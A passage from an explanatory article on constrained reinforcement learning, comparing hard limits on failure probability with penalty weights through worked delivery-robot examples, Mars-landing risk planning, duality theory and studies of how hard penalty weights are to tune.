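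The expected number of unsafe steps is easy to confuse with the probability of ever being unsafe. If 1% of runs enter a danger zone and each of them spends ten steps there, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, but the probability of ever being unsafe is 0.01. The policy therefore breaks a limit of 0.05 on the expected number but meets the same limit on the probability. A limit on the expected number is a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of them.

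If the first failure ends the run, the expected number of failures equals the probability of failure, because no run can fail twice. This is why the linear programme handles dead ends exactly. If runs continue after a failure, the modeller can get the same result by adding a marker to the state that records whether a failure has already happened. Discounting makes it less safe to limit the expected number of failures instead of the probability, because late unsafe steps count for less and the discounted total may fall below the true probability.

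Most work in safe reinforcement learning uses limits on averages. Wachi and colleagues list 23 representative algorithms for limiting expected cumulative cost and only four for limiting the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. One application may need several kinds of limit at once. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that has to stay within its fuel budget at all times, keep its average carbon dioxide emissions below a limit, and keep the probability of excessive wear small.

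### Landing on Mars within a risk limit

Operators of space missions already state acceptable risk as a probability. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by checking its probability of landing safely against a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) give these figures in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* and propose a way for a spacecraft to manage such risks itself. They considered penalties but argue that the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit. According to a note on the method in the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, a penalty "cannot explicitly bound the probability of mission failure".

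Their method uses the cautious substitute, adding up the probability of being in a forbidden state at each step and keeping the sum below the limit. When the risks are small, the sum only slightly overstates the probability of at least one failure. For example, if two steps carry independent risks of 1% and 2%, the sum is 3% and the true probability is 2.98%. The planner then solves an ordinary problem with a weight on failure, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts the weight until the plan meets the limit.

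To measure how cautious this is, Ono and colleagues planned a route past random obstacles on a 100 × 100 grid and simulated it 10,000 times for each limit.

| Limit | Planner's own estimate of failures per 10,000 runs | Failures in 10,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 805 |
| 1% | 95 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 6 |

The simulated failure rate was below the limit each time, but not far below it. The last figure is a rough estimate because it is based on only six failures.

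The main test simulated a Mars landing on real terrain, a square two kilometres across with four million possible landing positions. The lander can correct its course three times, by up to 3,000 metres, then 20, then 6, and a random error follows each correction. Landing on rocks or a steep slope counts as a failure. The aim is to minimise the distance the rover has to drive after landing to visit its scientific targets.

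| Limit | Estimated failure probability | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 0.0160% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

With a 1% limit, the lander aims near scientific target D. With a 0.1% limit, it aims near target E, where the drive is longer but there are fewer obstacles. None of the weights on failure produced a plan with a risk close to 0.1%, because the best aiming point jumps from D to E, which drops the risk to about a sixth of the 0.1% limit.

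The figures also show that once a plan satisfies the limit, the planner gives no weight to reducing the risk further. Moving from D to E reduces the risk about sixty-fold and adds seven metres of driving. Most people planning a mission would surely accept the longer drive, but under a 1% limit the planner chooses D, because both plans are permissible and D's drive is shorter. To discover this trade-off, someone has to solve the problem at several limits and compare the results.

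Ono and colleagues made that kind of comparison for a Moon landing, varying the travel time while keeping the risk limit at 10%. A longer journey lets the lander come down more steeply, which makes its landing point more predictable. Allowing 100 days instead of 10 shortened the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram studied a rover concept for 2018 in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*. They treated the landing and the drive as four successive decisions and minimised the drive under a limit on the probability of mission failure.

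### How hard the problem is to solve

The time needed to solve the linear programme grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, which computer scientists regard as manageable. That result depends on the system being allowed to choose at random and on the limit applying to an expected total. If either condition is missing, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

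To see why randomness helps, suppose the delivery robot serves 40 customers, with one drawn at random each day, and has a fast and a safe route to each. Switching a customer to the fast route reduces cost but adds risk. A deterministic policy has to pick the set of customers that saves the most without exceeding the total risk allowed. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and here there are 2^40 possible sets, about a trillion. The problem is easy if the robot can randomise. It ranks the customers by saving per unit of added risk, switches them to the fast route in that order until the next one would exceed the limit, and randomly divides that customer's deliveries between the two routes to use up the remaining risk.

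According to McMahan's summary, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with one limit, and with two limits it is NP-hard even to find a deterministic policy that satisfies both. Allowing random choices no longer makes the problem easy if the limit applies to something other than an expected total, such as the probability that a running total exceeds a budget (for example, the chance of using more than 100 units of battery). The linear programme avoids this difficulty for dead ends because the state already shows whether a run has failed. For a running total, the planner has to keep track of every amount the system might have used.

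*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that planning under a limit that must hold at every moment of every run is hard even with one state, two actions and no chance events.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also proves that choosing at random brings no benefit under such limits. Every policy the system might draw has to respect the limit by itself, so the system does at least as well by always using the best one. The delivery robot's draw between A and C helps only because the 5% limit applies to the average probability of failure over the two routes, and A alone would break it.

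Many of these problems become manageable when an approximate solution is enough. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds nearly optimal deterministic policies under a single limit, which can apply to an expected total, to every run, or to every moment of every run. McMahan's 2025 algorithm also handles limits on probabilities, several limits on expected totals, and mixtures of different kinds of limits, as long as the number of limits is fixed.

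The 2025 algorithm finds a policy that performs at least as well as the best one within the limit, but the policy may exceed the limit by a small amount ε, which the user chooses. If the limit is a 5% chance of using more than 100 units of battery, the policy may have up to a 5% + ε chance of using more than 100 + ε units. The computation takes longer when ε is smaller. McMahan proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can have a better kind of guarantee unless P = NP. A designer who can't accept any excess can give the algorithm a slightly stricter limit, but the resulting policy may then perform worse than the best one under the original limit.

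## Is there always a penalty that does the same job as a limit?

Under a 5% limit on failure, the delivery robot does best by taking route A with probability 4/9 and route C with probability 5/9, at an expected cost of 15.56. A standard theorem guarantees that some penalty weight can reproduce this lowest cost, but not that a planner using that penalty will return the right policy.

### The argument for a matching penalty

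The usual way to turn a limit into a penalty is to form the Lagrangian. It takes the amount by which a policy's failure probability exceeds the limit δ, multiplies it by a weight λ ≥ 0, and adds the result to the policy's cost:

L(π, λ) = C(π) + λ × (F(π) − δ)

For a fixed λ, the term λδ does not depend on the policy, so minimising the Lagrangian is the same as minimising the weighted objective with D = λ.

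We write d(λ) for the lowest value of L that any policy achieves. A policy that respects the limit has F(π) − δ ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at most its cost. Since d(λ) is no higher than that Lagrangian, every λ gives a lower bound on the cost of respecting the limit. For the robot with a 5% limit, the bounds are as follows.

| λ | Option with the lowest L | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not setting out | 4.75 |
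| 50 | Route A | 12.5 |
| 100 | Route A | 15 |
| 111.1 | Routes A and C tie | 15.56 |
| 200 | Route C | 12 |

The highest bound is 15.56, which equals the cost of the best random draw. Mathematicians call this equality strong duality, and the λ that gives the highest bound is the Lagrange multiplier.

Strong duality holds for constrained MDPs in general, provided the system may choose at random. For finite MDPs, it follows from the theory of linear programmes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for problems with continuous states and actions and discounted rewards. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy satisfies every limit with room to spare.

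The proof uses mixtures of policies. Let V(δ) be the lowest expected cost under the limit δ. Suppose the system uses the best policy for a 2% limit half the time and the best policy for an 8% limit the other half. This mixture fails at most 5% of the time, and its cost is the average of V(2%) and V(8%), so the best policy for a 5% limit can't cost more than that. The same argument works for any two limits, so between any two of its points the curve V never rises above the straight line joining them. V is therefore convex, and a standard result in optimisation then gives strong duality.

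### The multiplier is the price of a tighter limit

For any limit between 1% and 10%, the robot's best policy is a mixture of A and C, so V falls in a straight line from 20 to 10 as the limit rises. The slope of that line is −10/0.09, or −111.1. Tightening the limit from 5% to 4% raises the expected cost from 15.56 to 16.67, an increase of 1.11. The multiplier is this increase expressed per unit of probability instead of per percentage point, or 111.1.

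Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version, which also covers corners in the curve, where there is no single slope. The robot's curve has a corner at 10%. Tightening the limit below 10% costs 111.1 per unit of probability, but relaxing it saves only 11.1, because above 10% the robot can save money only by staying in the depot. Every number from 11.1 to 111.1 is a valid multiplier at that corner.

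Ding and colleagues use this price to choose the limit itself when the designer isn't sure what it should be. The designer states how much each relaxation would cost, and the system relaxes the limit until relaxing it further would cost as much as it saves. Suppose the company starts from 5% and assigns a cost of 0.25x² to relaxing the limit by x percentage points. Relaxing it further then costs 0.5x per point and saves 1.11 per point. These are equal at about x = 2.2, so the limit becomes about 7.2%.

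### Using the price as the penalty

If D is set to 111.1, an ordinary planner may return a policy that breaks the limit. With that penalty, route A has a total of 10 + 11.1 = 21.1 and route C has a total of 20 + 1.1 = 21.1, so every mixture of the two has the same total. The mixture that fails 5% of the time is among the best policies, but so is always taking route A, which breaks the limit by failing 10% of the time.

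Planners for ordinary MDPs normally return a deterministic policy, so they return A or C. Changing D slightly doesn't help, because any smaller weight rules out C and any larger one rules out A. The two policies tie only when D is exactly 1000/9, which a computer stores only approximately, so a rounding error may decide whether the robot loses 1% of its parcels or 10%.

A planner also can't infer the designer's limit from this penalty. The multiplier is 111.1 whether the limit is 2% or 9%, but the robot should take route A on one trip in nine under the 2% limit and on eight trips in nine under the 9% limit. The limit δ appears in the Lagrangian only in the constant λδ, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

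A penalty is still useful if the planner keeps the limit for a second step. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, describe an algorithm that searches for the penalty multiplier, collects all the actions that tie for best at that multiplier, and then solves a set of linear equations to mix them so that the policy meets the limits. For the robot, the last step is to solve 0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.05, which gives p = 4/9. The algorithm solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark instances, compared with 808 for the best earlier methods.

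### The route that no penalty selects

Some operators don't want a random choice. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári remarks that randomisation is "too hard to sell" in many applications, because people want to know why the system did what it did. If the robot has to use the same route every time, the best choice under a 5% limit is route B, at a cost of 18.

No penalty D selects B. For B to have a lower total than A, D must be above 160, since 18 + 0.05D < 10 + 0.1D. For B to have a lower total than C, D must be below 50, since 18 + 0.05D < 20 + 0.01D. On a chart of cost against failure probability, B lies above the straight line from A to C. Minimizing cost plus D times the failure probability can select different corners of the lower boundary as D changes, but it never selects a point above that boundary.

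Strong duality fails when random choices are not allowed. The highest lower bound is still 15.56, but the best single route has a cost of 18, and the difference of 2.44 is the duality gap. Schmalz and Trevizan point out that, because of this gap, an earlier method by Hong and Williams for finding deterministic policies needs a second stage that takes a lot of computation. After finding the multiplier, the method must go through deterministic policies one by one until it finds the best.

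The gap may be small in a large problem, where the lower boundary can have many corners close together. But size doesn't guarantee a small gap. In the simulated Mars landing, no weight produced a plan with a risk close to the 0.1% limit.

### A two-state example and a theorem

Szepesvári gives an even smaller example of the problem. A system is in one of two states, left or right. In the left state it can stay or move right, and in the right state it can only stay. There are two kinds of reward, and the system should earn as much of the first as possible while keeping the average of the second at zero or above.

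| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | +1 | −1 |
| Stay right | +1 | +1 |

Only the first step counts in the example. Suppose the system starts on the left 80% of the time. If it always moves right, the first reward averages 1, but the second averages −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which breaks the limit. If it always stays, it meets the limit, but the first reward averages only 0.2. The best policy is to move right with probability 1/4. The second reward then averages −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, and the first averages 0.4, twice the average under the best deterministic policy.

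Adding λ times the second reward to the first makes moving right worth 1 − λ and staying worth 0. The system always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy ties, including the one that breaks the limit whenever it can.

The best policy also depends on where the system is likely to start. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, it should move right with probability 2/3 instead of 1/4. An ordinary MDP has a single policy that is best for every starting distribution, so a planner can choose an action in each state without knowing how likely the system was to be there. With a limit on an average, the planner needs to know this, because successes in one state can offset failures in another.

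According to a theorem in the post, constrained MDPs can be rewritten as linear programmes but not, in general, as ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions. Some constrained MDPs have only randomised optimal policies, whereas every ordinary MDP of this kind has a deterministic one, whatever its rewards. For those constrained MDPs, no reward function on the same states and actions can therefore give exactly the same optimal policies.

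Szepesvári calls the mistaken step the "scalarization fallacy" and compares it with rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average with any strategy, including always playing rock. But always playing rock is a poor strategy, because Bob could change his play to exploit it. Alice is safe against any change only if she also plays each move a third of the time.

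The robot's Lagrangian has the same structure. If an opponent sees the robot's policy and then chooses λ to make L as large as possible, the result depends on the policy. For route A, L is 10 + 0.05λ, which the opponent can raise without bound. For route C, L is 20 − 0.04λ, so the opponent sets λ to zero and L is 20. For the mixture of A and C that fails with probability exactly 5%, λ has no effect and L is 15.56. All three policies give this same value when λ is fixed at 111.1, but the mixture gives the lowest L of the three when the opponent chooses λ.

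### Adding memory to the state

The theorem applies only when the states and actions stay the same. Suppose a company uses a fixed nine-day rota, sending the robot by route A on the first four days and by route C on the other five. The route is never chosen at random, yet the average failure probability is 5% and the average cost is 15.56. The robot needs to know which day of the rota it is, so the state has to include a counter. A penalty that varies with the counter, say 100 on the first four days and 120 on the rest, makes an ordinary planner return exactly this rota.

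*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a general method. Its example is a robot that monitors two regions connected only through a central area. From the centre the robot must go to one of the regions, and in a region it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. If it chooses each available action half the time, it spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which meets these requirements.

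No fixed pair of weights selects that behaviour. Suppose time in the centre is worth 1 and time in the regions is worth λ₁ and λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the centre at every second step, so at least one region gets at most a quarter of its time. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot stays forever in the region with that weight. If both are exactly 1, all policies tie, so the weights don't distinguish the optimal policy from any other.

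Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the constrained optimum is always among the policies that tie for best at the multiplier. Finding it among them can be as hard as the original problem, and in this example the two problems are the same. They therefore make the multipliers part of the state and keep updating them while the robot runs. A region's weight rises while the robot spends too little time there and falls once the robot has caught up, so the weight tracks the shortfall. The robot switches between policies that would each break the requirements if followed permanently, but its averages over time meet them.

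In a larger simulation, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The method needs a long run to average over. A robot that only ever makes one delivery has no record to consult, so it can get a failure probability between those of two routes only by choosing between them at random.

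A fixed reward also fails to capture some goals other than limits. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, such as visiting all parts of a building as evenly as possible or matching how often an expert visits each part. Constrained MDPs are a special case. The paper proves that for some of these goals no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies, so no choice of weights yields the solution.

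The title of their paper nevertheless calls reward "enough", because they let the reward change. An ordinary learning algorithm solves a series of problems, each with a reward adjusted based on earlier policies, and the average of the resulting policies approaches the optimum. Each policy may be a poor solution by itself. The difficulty is therefore in getting one finished policy from one fixed reward.

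### When the policy is a neural network

A matching penalty is less certain to exist if the system can't mix its policies freely. In modern reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour, so the policies a network can represent may not include the mixtures that strong duality depends on.

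Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use an example with a single parameter x between 0 and π/2:

minimise cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε

We can think of cos(x) as a policy's cost and sin(x) as its failure measure. Raising x lowers the cost and increases failure, so the solution is to raise x until sin(x) reaches the limit ε. With ε = 0.5, this happens at x = π/6, where the cost is about 0.866.

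The penalised version minimises cos(x) + c × sin(x). This function bulges upwards over the range, so its lowest point is at one of the two ends. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the failure measure is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where there is no failure but the cost is 1. If c = 1, the two ends tie, and no point between them is a minimum.

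Calculus gives a Lagrange multiplier of 0.577 for this solution, which is the rate at which the best achievable result worsens as the limit is tightened slightly. With this multiplier as the penalty, the penalised total is 1 at x = 0, 0.577 at x = π/2 and 1.155 at the correct answer, which is the highest and therefore worst total in the range. This is a worse failure than in the robot example, where the right penalty at least left the best policy tied for first place.

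On a chart of cost against failure, the possible values of x trace a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. As with route B, no fixed penalty selects any point between the ends of the curve. Ramirez and colleagues note that penalties miss solutions wherever the trade-off curve bends this way, and that checking for such a bend requires knowing the curve near the limit. Anyone who knows that part of the curve has already solved the constrained problem. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training can reach the solution that a fixed coefficient misses.

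Random choice would again close the gap. If the system picks x = 0 or x = π/2 with equal probability, its average failure measure is 0.5, which is within the limit, and its average cost is 0.5, which is lower than 0.866. This cost equals the highest lower bound that the Lagrangian gives, so strong duality holds again once the system can choose randomly between two settings of the parameter.

Paternain and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible network needs no such draw between networks. They consider networks that can imitate any policy, including randomised ones, to within an error ε in the action probabilities of every state. For these networks, the duality gap is at most

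(B₀ + λB) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B are the largest rewards per step for the objective and the constraint, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the multiplier of a slightly stricter problem. Suppose both rewards are at most 1, λ is 10, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01. The bound is then 11, on a scale where the highest possible total reward is 100. The gap shrinks in proportion to ε, but a high discount factor or a large multiplier makes the guarantee loose.

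They tested the effect of flexibility on a grid with a safe bridge and a shorter unsafe one, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved each weighted problem exactly. It grew as they forced larger blocks of the grid to share the same action probabilities, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

This result helps less than its title suggests, as Paternain and colleagues partly acknowledge. It requires the system to solve each weighted problem at least approximately, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. Most networks in use also lack the necessary flexibility, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a single distribution over actions. Such a network can't represent a policy of steering left around a pillar half the time and right the other half. A zero gap also means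 only that two numbers are equal. In the monitoring example, from a group that includes all four of the same researchers, the gap is zero but the multipliers don't determine which policy to use.

Strong duality also depends on knowing how likely each outcome of an action is. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers systems that must perform well in the worst case over a range of possible transition probabilities. It gives an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when the range narrows to a single known value.

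### When a penalty and a limit do agree

A penalty does the same job as a limit if it gives the best policy within the limit a lower weighted total than every other policy. In the robot example, this happens at two limits. If the limit is 10%, the best policy is route A, and any D between 11.1 and 111.1 selects it. If the limit is 1%, the best policy is route C, and any D above 111.1 selects it. Both ranges are wide because each limit falls exactly on a corner of the trade-off curve. Designers rarely choose such limits, since they would need to know the corners first.

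The two also agree when the limit makes no difference. If the lowest-cost policy already fails rarely enough, the multiplier is zero and the planner can minimise cost alone. If several policies tie for the lowest cost, it still has to pick one that respects the limit. In the benchmark problems that Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm solved, an average of only 0.62 limits per problem had a non-zero multiplier, although some problems had as many as eight.

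A penalty can most easily replace a limit in smooth problems with a convex trade-off, which may be why the two instructions look interchangeable. Suppose a robot can choose any speed v, takes 10/v units of time, and fails with probability 0.01v². A 4% limit on failure allows a speed of up to 2, at which the robot takes 5 units of time. With a penalty D for failure, the robot instead minimises 10/v + 0.01Dv², which has a single minimum at v³ = 500/D, so D = 62.5 gives the same speed. A 1% limit allows a speed of up to 1, which corresponds to D = 500. Each limit has a matching penalty, and a small error in D causes only a small error in the speed.

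Ramirez and colleagues state that, in general, if the cost is strictly convex and the constraint is convex, the constrained solution is the only minimiser of the penalised cost at the right coefficient. Finite MDPs can't meet this condition exactly, because their trade-off curves consist of straight segments. All the policies along a segment tie at one coefficient, and those between its ends are not optimal at any other.

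Penalising only the amount by which the failure probability exceeds the limit, rather than all failure, avoids the ties. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves an inequality that implies this works for any weight above the multiplier, so the designer doesn't need to know the multiplier exactly. With a weight of 120 and a 5% limit, route A has a total of 10 + 120 × 0.05 = 16, B has 18, C has 20, and the right mixture has 15.56, the lowest of any policy.

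But a planner for ordinary MDPs can't apply this penalty, because the excess depends on the whole policy and can't be read from a single run. Losing one parcel doesn't show whether the robot fails 4% of the time or 6%. The planner has to compute the policy's failure probability and compare it with δ, so the designer still has to state the limit.

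## Why are penalty weights hard to tune?

A designer who wants the delivery robot to lose at most 5% of its parcels, but can only set a penalty, has to choose a weight, run the planner or train the system, measure how often it fails, and try again until the weight is right. Ramirez and colleagues recorded such a search in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most half of its connections to stay active, a limit that matters when a network has to fit on a small device. The penalty was a coefficient times the fraction of active connections.

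| Training run | Coefficient | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The first two runs gave results on either side of the 50% target. Each later run used the geometric mean of the two closest coefficients, and the search ended once the result was within one percentage point of the target. All seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training examples correctly, so the wrong coefficients hardly reduced accuracy here. Each run took about eight minutes, and the whole search took about an hour.

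Seven runs would take a lot of computation for a network that needs weeks to train. This search was also easy, because it involved a single weight, the fraction of active connections fell steadily as that weight rose, and inspecting the finished network once was enough to measure the fraction. Tuning a penalty for failure often has none of these advantages.

### A weight has no scale of its own

Whether a penalty of 200 is large or small depends on the costs it is added to. Suppose the delivery robot's costs are in minutes, and a programmer converts the cost table to seconds but leaves D at 200. Route A now totals 600 + 0.1 × 200 = 620 and route C totals 1,202, while staying in the depot still totals 200, so the robot always stays in the depot. The programmer has to raise D to 12,000 to restore the original behaviour, whereas a 5% limit on failure would have needed no change.

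The mismatch is harder to notice when the quantities have nothing in common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the rewards that researchers had used to train simulated self-driving cars. It reports that the reward Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the CARLA driving simulator gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. The car earns that back by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka deducted 10 points for a collision in a roundabout, but their car earns almost 5 points every tenth of a second at its best speed, so it makes up for the collision in about 0.2 seconds.

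Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers use trial and error partly because they have no principled way to weigh quantities with different units. They propose converting everything to money. Some of the prices already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million when it assessed small reductions in risk. Converting to money solves the problem of scale wherever people accept the price, as with the lost parcel, whose compensation is known. It helps less with a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, which Knox and colleagues also want the reward to cover but admit is hard to define.

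### Long plateaus and sudden jumps

The robot takes route A at every D between 11.1 and 111.1, so a designer who starts at D = 20 and raises it in steps of 10 sees no change in behaviour after nine increases. The tenth raises D to 120, and the failure rate drops from 10% to 1%. The designer can't tell from the first nine results that a change is near, or that it will overshoot a target of 5%.

Ramirez and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment. They trained a simple classifier to sort 400 points into two classes, while requiring it to give the first class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients from zero to 100, with the non-zero ones spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave average probabilities between 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The coefficient that came closest to 70%, 2.15, met the requirement but reduced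 accuracy to 74%.

They then used the same 20 numbers to set how fast the weight changes in a method that adjusts it during training. Fifteen of the 20 settings reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The five smallest missed it, including zero, which left the weight unchanged.

A fixed weight might still work here. Ramirez and colleagues say that a finer search may well find a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15, and the adaptive method's weight settled at 1.83 in nearly every successful run, which suggests where to look. But the comparison shows that a fixed penalty has to be set within a narrow interval around that number, whereas the speed setting can be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

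Walking robots can show even sharper jumps. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated four-legged robot to move forward on rough ground. The reward was its speed minus a weight times the power its motors used.

| Weight on power | Average speed | Average power penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 m/s | 55 W |
| 0.001 | 1.25 m/s | 775 W |
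| 0.0003 | 1.24 m/s | 1,557 W |
| 0.0001 | 1.24 m/s | 1,656 W |

At the highest weight, 0.003, the robot stood still. At each of the other three, it reached the end of the course before time ran out. Lowering the weight to 0.001 was enough to make the robot run, and lowering it another tenfold, to 0.0001, made no difference to its speed. None of the four weights produced a slow walk.

The worst jumps pass through a region where every outcome gets worse. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a grid world built to test whether learning systems avoid needless damage. Patterns of living cells grow and die there by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for removing red cells or filling blue squares, and fragile green patterns are often in its way. A designer can't list every possible kind of damage, so Wainwright and Eckersley used a general penalty for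 every cell that differs from its starting state. In levels without random events, a penalty of 1 per cell gave the best compromise, although the agents still did a lot of damage. With larger penalties, they tended to do nothing and never finished their tasks.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports further searches in the same world. When the task was to remove red cells, the exact penalty hardly mattered below about 0.35. As the penalty rose above that value, the agents became less useful and soon stopped completing the task. The damage fell only once they had stopped, so the search found no good compromise.

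When the task was to fill blue squares, every agent in the search had a combined score below zero, and an agent that does nothing would score exactly zero. The combined score is itself a weighted sum that gives 75 points for completing the whole task and deducts up to 200 for side effects. With a smaller deduction, some of the agents might have scored better than doing nothing. The choice of weights therefore also affects how designers judge the results of tuning.

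### The right weight depends on the world

A weight that gives the desired behaviour today may give a different one after the costs or risks change. Suppose the delivery company sets D = 200, at which the robot takes route C and loses 1% of its parcels. The cost of every route might then triple because electricity becomes more expensive, or better tyres might halve the risk on every route while the costs stay the same.

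| Situation at D = 200 | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Robot's choice | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 28 | 22 | C | 1% |
| All route costs triple | 50 | 64 | 62 | A | 10% |
| All route risks halve | 20 | 23 | 21 | A | 5% |

In both cases the robot switches to route A. Tripling the costs raises its failure rate from 1% to 10%. Halving the risks raises it from 1% to 5%, although every route is safer than before.

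The second result follows from the exchange rate. At D = 200, the robot accepts up to 2 units of extra cost per percentage point of risk removed, and choosing C over A originally added only 1.11 units per point. With the better tyres, route C still adds 10 units of cost but removes only 4.5 points of risk. That is 2.22 units per point, which exceeds the limit of 2.

If a lost parcel really costs the company 200, the robot is right to switch each time, because the extra safety is no longer worth the extra cost. But if the company chose 200 because it produced a 1% failure rate, it now has a failure rate it didn't choose. With a 1% limit instead of a penalty, the robot would keep to route C after the costs tripled. After the risks halved, it would take route A on one trip in nine and C on the rest, which lowers the expected cost to 18.9 and keeps the failure rate at 1%.

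To predict the switching points, a designer has to know each alternative's cost and probability of failure, which the designer wanted the planner to work out. People often use reinforcement learning to avoid writing a model, so the designer may not have one to calculate these from.

Wainwright and Eckersley found that their penalty failed when the dynamics changed. Some of their levels contain a device that keeps creating new cells at random. The penalty also penalizes the agent for these cells, because they differ from the starting state, so the agent builds up large losses soon after the start whatever it does. Agents trained with the penalty performed much worse in these levels. They also had an incentive to destroy the random patterns, since this brought the grid closer to its starting state.

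Changing the designer's goal can also require a new weight. Bohez and colleagues also trained walking robots to match a target speed, and stopped rewarding speed above the target. Of the four weights they tried, 0.001 brought the robot closest to targets between 0.1 and 0.4 metres per second, 0.0003 to a target of 0.5, and 0.0001 to a target of 0.6. With an adaptive weight, the robot stayed within 0.05 metres per second of every target.

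Driving conditions change constantly, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that good driving depends on the region, the weather and whether the car is in a city. A designer who tunes a collision penalty on dry motorways has little reason to expect the same penalty to work on icy streets.

### Several weights at once

Most real systems can fail in more than one way, and each way may need its own weight. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how this affects the search for weights in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. At the games company Ubisoft, they trained video game characters to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. They gave each requirement a penalty and tried seven values for each, from 0.1 to 10 times the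 scale of the main reward.

| Requirements with a penalty | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and performed well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Each run in the table trained for 3 million steps, so the last search used about a billion steps and found nothing usable. Five requirements would take 7^5 = 16,807 runs on the same kind of grid.

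All seven penalties met the requirement to look at the marker, because looking at it hardly interferes with walking. Lava often lies on the way to the goal, so a low penalty let the character walk through it and a high one interfered with reaching the goal.

Only two pairs of weights in the grid succeeded, 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. The pairs 0.10 with 1.0 and 0.25 with 2.0 both failed. The right value for each weight therefore depends on the other, so a designer can't tune them one at a time.

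A grid of seven values is coarse, so good combinations may lie between its points. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search method would reduce the work. Stating the requirements as limits was also difficult. When they imposed five limits at once and let the system adjust the weights, the character respected all five but never learned to reach the goal. It succeeded only after they added a sixth limit requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of attempts.

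Overlapping penalties make the interaction worse. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both cover collision damage to the car, so raising either one increases the total penalty for a dented bumper. The collision penalty also covers injuries, and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. To change the penalty for injuries alone, the designer has to separate the two penalties into parts that don't overlap.

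### Rare failures give little feedback

The safer a system is, the more runs it takes to find out whether its penalty weight is right. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 runs will include no failures about 37% of the time. The designer might then conclude that the penalty is too high and lower it.

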